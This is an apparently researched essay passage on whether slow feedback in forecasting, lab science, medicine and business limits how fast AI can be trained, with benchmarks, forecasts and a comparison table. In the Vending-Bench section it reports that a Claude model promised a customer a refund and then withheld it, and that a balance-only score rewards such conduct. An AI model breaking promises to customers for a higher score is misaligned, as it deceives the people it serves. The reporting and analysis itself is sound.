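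Training on such results would be slow. By a standard rule of thumb, detecting an average effect of 0.2 standard deviations with 80% probability takes about 400 businesses in each group, though good data from before the trial can reduce that number. The Kenyan trial was smaller, so it could have missed a modest average benefit. A developer comparing two versions of an assistant this way might need 800 businesses and five months to learn which was better.

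### Simulated businesses

Simulators avoid both the wait for results and the risk of ruining anyone financially. *Vending-Bench* (2025) puts a language model in charge of a simulated vending machine. The model researches products, emails suppliers and checks its cash and stock. For physical tasks, it instructs a second AI agent to fill the machine, set prices and collect the money. Every action moves the simulated clock forward, and the model can also skip to the next day.

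A later version, Vending-Bench 2, lasts a simulated year, and in its Arena, several models compete, each running one machine. *AutoVend* (2026), which tests models on several vending sites, lists other tests in which models run a supermarket or up to four online shops. It also points out that the final balance does little to explain why a model succeeded. Ordering too much stock in March may leave a model short of cash in June, so some of these tests trace gains and losses to particular actions.

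Scores have risen quickly. In February 2026, Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had turned $500 into an average of about $8,000 over the simulated year. But the model had promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it. A test that scores only the final balance rewards breaking such a promise if the customer has no way to complain, warn others or stay away.

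Real customers were harder to handle. In 2025, in an experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs let an earlier Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Staff talked it into discounts, it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and the shop lost money. Later that year, newer models with better tools mostly made a profit, though staff could still persuade them to make bad deals. The staff were unusual customers, because many of them enjoyed testing the AI.

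A simulator's customers follow rules written by its designers or made up by another language model. Suppose a drink costs the shop $1, and simulated customers buy 50 a day at $2 or 35 a day at $3. The higher price raises daily profit from $50 to $70, so a model trained there would learn to charge $3. But if 5% of real customers stopped using the machine each week because of the price, daily profit would fall below $50 after seven weeks. The workshop described a similar pattern in video games, where charging players aggressively raises revenue until they leave.

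Designers can simulate customers with memory, but only if they already know how real customers behave over time. Csaszar and colleagues suggest building "market engines" that would let models practise business decisions much as robots practise in simulated physics. Unlike physical laws, customers and competitors react when a company changes its strategy, and learning how they react takes the same slow experiments that the simulator is meant to replace.

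## Is slow feedback a fixed limit on how fast AI can be trained?

Slow feedback makes training harder in experimental science, medicine and business. The argument that it also sets a limit no amount of money can move rests on three premises:

- a model becomes skilled at a task only by making many attempts that somebody checks;
- in some fields nobody can hurry the check;
- later attempts depend on the results of earlier ones, so they can't all run at once.

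If all three are true, a model that needed ten dependent rounds of a five-year clinical trial would take at least 50 years to train, however many computers its developer bought.

Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* supports the second and third premises. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic and used to work in biology. He writes that cells and animals "run at a fixed speed", and that scientists often need many experiments in sequence, each building on the last. A project such as curing a cancer may therefore take a minimum amount of time that greater intelligence can't reduce. He compares this to an air force short of planes, which gains little from more pilots. The other limits he lists are missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, human constraints such as the rules for clinical trials, and the laws of physics.

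Amodei is writing about what a very capable AI could accomplish, not how to train one, but the same limits apply to training if the reward comes from the same experiments. He thinks progress could still be fast, because perhaps one major discovery a year drives over half of the progress in biology, and more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. For example, scientists had known of the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for anyone to realise that it could edit genes. The delay seems to have come from the lack of an idea, not from slow experiments. His estimate is a guess based on a few famous cases, as he more or less admits, and it doesn't cover how long the experiments after each discovery would take.

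### Long tasks and long waits

An older argument links slow feedback to the cost of training. Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report for Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Her estimate depended on the task's effective horizon length, which is roughly how much experience a model must process to tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. In her formula,

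*training computation = F × H × K × P^α*

*P* is the number of parameters (weights) in the model, and *K × P^α* is the number of samples it needs to learn from. *H* is the effective horizon length of each sample in "subjective seconds". A subjective second is the time the model takes to process about as much as a person does in one second, and *F* is the computation the model uses in that time. If everything else stays the same, learning a task with a horizon of one day takes 86,400 times as much computation as learning a task with a horizon of one second.

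*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by a researcher at the institute Epoch AI, compares balancing a pole on one's hand with running a company. The pole gives feedback in under a second and the company in months or years, so their horizons could differ by a factor of up to 100 million. But the researcher tentatively concludes that nobody can use the formula in practice to predict how much training a task needs. A developer can do most of the training on short tasks, or start with easy versions of a long one. People learning to run a company also get much of their feedback long before the annual accounts, for instance when a customer turns down an offer.

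The formula counts the model's experience rather than calendar days. Running a shop for a year of simulated time is a long task, because the model has a great deal to process before it gets its final score. Writing a one-page forecast of next year's inflation is a short task with a long wait. The model works for a few minutes, and then nothing has to run until the statistics office publishes the figure. A long task needs a lot of computation, which money can buy, whereas a long wait takes time but little computation, unless the outcome is so noisy that the model needs many more samples.

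Cotra's estimates centred on the 2050s, which Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) no longer considers plausible. Her forecast was too late partly because it underestimated how fast effective computing power would grow. This error is therefore weak evidence about horizon length, because developers could have reached the same capabilities early by having more computation than she expected.

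### Why longer tasks have not slowed progress

In 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Blog prize for the big questions about AI*, offered money for an explanation of why AI progress seemed as fast as ever despite longer tasks. Some people had expected a slowdown because a model that works for days before anyone can grade it gets less reward per unit of computation. Developers had also increased the computation they used for reinforcement learning many times over between GPT-4 and o3, and couldn't soon do so again. But Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, and attributed it to reasoning models.

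Patel received more than 600 essays on his four questions, but none of the three winners chose this question. Several people published answers elsewhere.

The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?*, suggests that developers may be getting far more out of the same computers, partly by fixing mistakes in their training software. He also thinks long tasks require traits other than intelligence, such as persistence. In one well-known test, models refused to write out the hundreds of moves that a puzzle required, although they could do any small part of it. If the models failed for lack of persistence, a developer could greatly extend the tasks they complete without teaching them much that is new. Goedecke also doubts that people can judge how fast models are improving once the models are about as clever as the people judging them.

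12 Grams of Carbon's *Why is AI still scaling?* attributes most of the progress to better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It argues that pretraining limits what a model can do, and that reinforcement learning helps the model reach that limit. As evidence, it links the biggest jumps in performance to newly pretrained models, but companies publish too little about their training to confirm the link. Epoch's finding is also evidence against any version of this view in which reinforcement learning plays a minor role, because developers use reinforcement learning to make reasoning models.

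*What comes next with reinforcement learning*, a 2025 Interconnects article by the language-model training researcher Nathan Lambert, offers a simpler explanation. OpenAI's Deep Research tool can generate millions of tokens answering one question. Lambert infers from OpenAI's brief description that the company rewarded the model for shorter browsing and tool-use tasks, not for the final report. If so, the long runs come from prompting the model and letting it continue. If other developers do the same, the penalty for long tasks has hardly applied, because developers have mostly avoided training on long tasks from start to finish.

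Lambert is mildly pessimistic about going further. In 2025, models wrote 10,000 to 100,000 tokens per answer in training. The ambitious tasks then under discussion would take 1 million to 100 million, with feedback after hours or days. Research on such tasks would resemble robotics, where the best methods do not rely on reinforcement learning from start to finish. Reinforcement learning usually needs many tries at similar problems, often in thousands of simulators at once, and harder real-world problems offer fewer tries and fewer simulators.

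Models can learn a lot from few grades, even though each pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit of information by Toby Ord's calculation, described earlier. In *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, Beren Millidge (2026) writes that he once agreed with Ord's reasoning but was puzzled that models often improve strongly within as few as ten training steps. His explanation is that all the information from reinforcement learning concerns success at the task, while most of the far larger amount from pretraining concerns which word comes next, which seldom matters to the result. He points out that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well than reinforcement learning, even though imitation gives it feedback on every token.

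Millidge calls his account speculative, and it depends on the model being nearly able to do the task already. Suppose the model succeeds once in 1,000 tries. Only 1.6% of groups of 16 attempts will contain a success, and under GRPO the model learns nothing from the rest. If it succeeds once in ten tries, 81% of groups will contain a success. Developers therefore use "mid-training" to raise the success rate before reinforcement learning begins. In mid-training, the model learns to predict text that resembles the target task.

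This is only partly encouraging for slow fields. If the outcomes for each training step took a month to arrive, ten steps would take ten months and 300 steps would take 25 years. Millidge's explanation also works best for clean rewards like those in mathematics and code, and grades in medicine and business are noisier.

Longer tasks may still be harder to train AI on, even though progress hasn't slowed. Developers may have made up for the difficulty with extra effort. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that steady trends in AI depend on a stream of hard-won advances, and that progress would have slowed without them. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, doubts that models have become much better at learning from each example, and thinks developers have mainly supplied more and better data. He says each new skill takes at least hundreds of human experts, who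 write examples and marking schemes, and that the industry supplying such data earns billions of dollars a year.

All these replies are about long tasks, especially in programming, where a computer can test the finished work soon after the model stops. They show that a developer can train a model on short pieces of work and get useful behaviour over days. They give no direct evidence about work that is quick to do but takes years to check.

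### Someone has to wait, but not always the model

The best evidence about long waits comes from fields where feedback is slow. AI forecasters seem to have improved mostly through better general models and research software, not through training on outcomes. On the archived CRISPR screens, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept about nine-tenths of its advantage over random choice without access to its earlier results.

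The premise that a model needs many checked attempts of its own is therefore false as stated. It is still plausible that somebody has to wait for outcomes before a model can learn from them, even if the model doesn't have to wait again. Gemini could identify which genes were worth testing because biologists had run experiments for decades and published the results. Similarly, a model that learns from a medical textbook benefits from the years doctors spent following patients.

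Skills can also carry over from fields where checking is fast, which is the spillover Toner hopes for. General reasoning, programming and statistics are all useful to a scientist. But this spillover can't supply facts that nobody has discovered. A model can't learn from mathematics whether a new molecule damages the liver, though training on mathematics may help it design a better test.

Educating Silicon's *Where is the world rich in feedback?* is less optimistic about transfer. It was written soon after OpenAI's first reasoning model, which had improved greatly at mathematics and code but hardly at all at writing. The essay ranks fields by how fast and cheap their feedback is, and expects AI to advance fastest in those at the top. Games rank highest. DeepMind's AlphaZero took hours to surpass centuries of human knowledge of Go, because the rules of the game let it check the result of every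 match. Medicine has no equivalent set of rules, and the essay suggests that even a very good simulation of biology would probably not replace clinical trials, though it might greatly reduce the number that fail.

### Which waits can money shorten?

Some waits for results can't be shortened, but people tend to assume the same of much longer waits. In the six-month project by OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, the reactions could have fitted into about five days, and spending more money can shorten much of the rest. The biology takes up a far larger share of the round in a CRISPR screen that grows cells under a drug for 14 days.

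Even delays caused by biology can shrink over the years. Amodei distinguishes between limits that are hard in the short run and limits that stay hard. Scientists might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, which would shorten an experiment from months to days or weeks. He also thinks unnecessary bureaucracy causes some of the delay in clinical trials. But scientists have to check that a new method gives the same answers as the old one, which means waiting for the old one's results at least once. The heart drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats but increased deaths show why this check is necessary.

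Stored records remove the wait for questions that have already been answered, although building a realistic environment from them takes work. ivy0's *Reinforcement Learning on Forecasting Will Give Us a Superhuman Forecaster* describes a "cached internet" for training forecasters. The model searches and opens web pages, but the software serves it old versions of Wikipedia, dated news and archived copies of websites, and cuts off financial data at the forecast date. ivy0 had first trained models on fixed summaries, and they stopped improving at a level that depended on the length of the summary. When the model could do its own research, its forecasts kept improving for as long as ivy0 paid for training.

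Existing records don't contain the outcomes of things nobody has tried, so a developer needs new trials to learn them. Patel, in *More open questions*, suggests how these trials might pay for themselves. A company could hire an AI system for a month's trial, get useful work from it and send a report card to the developer. Ten thousand such trials would produce 10,000 grades a month. But Toner points out that an AI agent has to be useful before people will use it enough to generate such data. A one-month report card also reflects only what the employer can see by then, so it may miss a bad decision whose harm appears two years later.

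### Must each round wait for the last?

The need for dependent rounds is the least settled of the three premises. In the theory described earlier, a few large batches can be nearly as good as constant feedback for choosing between known options, but tasks in which each step opens up the next may require many rounds. Amodei thinks that many, perhaps most, major discoveries in biology are independent, so scientists could pursue them at the same time. This would increase the number of discoveries per decade without shortening any single project.

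Late grades are a particular problem for language models, because by the time a grade arrives, training has already changed the model that made the attempt. Millidge reports that reinforcement learning on language models can stall or collapse when the attempts come from even a moderately outdated version of the model. Older game-playing systems learned well from old attempts. His tentative explanation is that a pretrained model is already so finely tuned that a slightly wrong update does more harm than good.

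Developers can correct for stale attempts by reweighting them, much as researchers reweight hospital records to evaluate a new treatment rule. The correction also fails in the same way, because a few attempts can end up with enormous weights. Interconnects treats learning from late and outdated attempts as one of two problems that developers must solve before reinforcement learning can reach tasks with sparse rewards. (The other is working out which of millions of tokens deserve the credit.)

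Forecasting avoids the problem because, once an event resolves, the developer can give the current model the information that was available on the original forecast date, ask for a new forecast and grade it against the outcome. This also works with an archive that covers every option, such as a CRISPR screen that tested all 20,000 genes, because it has a result for whichever gene the current model chooses. It doesn't work for most business decisions, because nobody knows how the alternatives would have turned out.

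A developer facing long delays can update the model rarely, after large batches of outcomes, so that few attempts come from an outdated version of the model. With a 90-day delay, this allows about four updates a year. Whether that is enough depends on how much the model has to learn from outcomes. Four updates may be enough for a strong model that needs only a slight adjustment, but probably not for one that has to discover a new kind of treatment.

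### Training, improving and proving

"Slow feedback limits AI" can mean three different things, and the evidence for them differs a great deal.

Slow feedback doesn't usually prevent developers from training a useful model. In every field compared here, they have trained models on past data, using old news for forecasting models, earlier screening experiments for gene-selection models, archived images for mammogram-reading models and past clicks for advertising models. The exceptions are tasks that have no relevant records and that current models almost never get right, because a trainer then has neither past answers to use nor successes to reinforce.

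Slow feedback more plausibly limits how far a model can improve beyond existing records. Neither the hospital records nor the xenobot archive can show what an untried treatment would do. To find out, somebody has to run new trials and wait. The limit varies by field, because a new round takes about a month for antibodies but years for a drug meant to prevent heart attacks. The length of a round limits how many rounds fit into a year but not how much a model gains from each, and a more capable model can gain more by choosing better experiments.

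Slow feedback most firmly limits how soon anyone can prove that a model works. It takes at least five years to show that a system makes good five-year forecasts, unless it is tested on past events, which brings problems of leakage and hindsight. Recruiting more women for the Swedish mammography trial would have made its two-year count of missed cancers more precise, but would not have produced it sooner.

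A trial's results also go out of date, as those from the Kenyan clinics did when newer models replaced the one tested. They are still evidence about a newer version if it differs only in being more accurate, but somebody has to judge whether that is the only difference. A hospital that insisted on direct proof for each version would always use old software.

A model may therefore be better than its predecessor for years before anyone can demonstrate it. This matters most where mistakes are dangerous, because a regulator has good reason to delay the use of an unproven model that recommends treatments. A company, by contrast, can try an unproven advertising model on 1% of its customers and accept the loss if it fails.

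### The four fields compared

In the table, M marks a figure that a study, company or platform has reported, and J marks a judgement. The measured figures are examples from the studies discussed earlier and may not be typical of the field.

| | Forecasting | Laboratory science | Medicine | Business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Typical delay** | Days to years (J); 50 days before ForecastBench's main ranking (M) | 20 hours for a cell-free reaction, 14 days for one CRISPR screen (M); months for animals (J, Amodei) | 14 days in the Kenyan clinic trial, two years for missed breast cancers (M); decades for some outcomes (J) | Three days to three months for most online tests (M); years for a new market (J) |
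| **Scope for parallel trials** | Very large (J); 500 questions per ForecastBench round (M) | Large where robots do the work (J); 1,656 to 7,809 recipes per step at Ginkgo (M) | Large but expensive (J); 105,934 women in the Swedish trial (M) | 10,000 to over 100,000 tests a year on big platforms (M); almost none for a merger (J) |
| **Stock of past outcomes** | 52,183 questions from one news archive (M); few that test forecasts over years (J) | 1,389 CRISPR screens in one study (M); patchy, with failures missing (J) | Very large, but doctors chose the treatments (J); 17,083 admissions used to train the AI Clinician (M) | Large for clicks and sales, mostly private (J); small for rare decisions (J) |
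| **Need for dependent rounds** | Low (J) | Moderate to high (J); studies used 4 to 10 rounds (M) | High for new treatments, low for reading scans (J) | Low for prices and adverts, high for strategy (J) |
| **What money can shorten** | Writing questions, at about four cents each (M); not the wait for new events (J) | Queues, handling and supply (J); not cell growth (J) | Recruitment and paperwork (J); not the follow-up period (J) | The time to reach enough customers (J); not their long-run reactions (J) |

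The argument for a fixed limit relies most on the entries for dependent rounds, but almost all of these are judgements. The studies report how many rounds researchers ran, not how many they needed.

### A property of the field or a lack of investment?

If AI is weak in a field with slow feedback, the delay may be holding it back, or developers may have spent little on it. ivy0 thinks developers have neglected forecasting. Training the open model DeepSeek V3.1 for a few thousand dollars reportedly produced a larger gain on 100 past questions from a Metaculus tournament than general models made in two years, from GPT-4o to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Large laboratories spent vastly more over those two years, so ivy0 concludes that they can't have been trying to improve forecasting.

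If the result holds up, waiting for events was not what limited forecasting. But it comes from one developer's own test on a small set of old questions, and ivy0 acknowledges that the system did not beat the best systems, which combine several models with elaborate research software. The inference about the laboratories is also indirect. Google DeepMind and xAI both enter systems in ForecastBench, so they pay at least some attention to forecasting.

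The effects of investment and delay are also hard to separate because delay discourages investment. Suppose that the same budget could improve a coding model in a month or a drug-discovery model in five years. A company that needs revenue will choose the coding model, even if both projects would succeed. So the billions spent on practice tasks for programming and office work, and the low spending on medicine, don't show that the same money would achieve little in medicine or that investors have overlooked an easy opportunity there. Educating Silicon expects new companies to grow up around slow fields by finding cheap ways to collect feedback and keeping it to themselves, as Tesla does with driving data. If that happens, some limits that look natural today will turn out to have been shortages of data that more spending could have fixed.

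The simplest evidence that would help tell the two explanations apart is a record of where the time goes in each round. If a laboratory doubles its spending on staff and machines and its rounds get much shorter, the delay came mostly from a lack of investment. If the rounds barely change because cells still need 14 days to grow, the delay is a property of the experiment, at least until someone invents a faster method.

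Learning curves also help show what limits performance. AssayFormer was still improving when its developers ran out of past screens to train it on, which suggests that more completed experiments would help even if each one took just as long. If performance had levelled off before the data ran out, the limit would more likely be the method or the irreducible uncertainty of biology.

Researchers can use the archived CRISPR screens to test whether dependent rounds are needed, without new laboratory work. They could have a model test 1,000 genes, split across one, three, ten or 50 rounds. If three rounds found nearly as many hits as 50, the delay between rounds would matter little for such screens, and laboratories could save months by using larger batches. If the number of hits kept rising with the number of rounds, working in sequence would have a benefit that parallel work could not fully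 replace.

A developer could measure the effect of delay on training by adding it to mathematics problems, which can be graded immediately. The developer would train a model on these problems as usual, then repeat the training with every grade held back for ten, 100 or 1,000 updates. A second experiment could keep the number of attempts at DeepSeek's 5.3 million but split them into four, 20 or 100 rounds instead of about 650. Cost, noise and problem difficulty would stay the same, so any drop in performance would come from the late grades or the smaller number of rounds. The results would not transfer exactly to medicine, where outcomes are noisier, but they would replace Wei's threshold of a few seconds with a measured curve of performance against delay.
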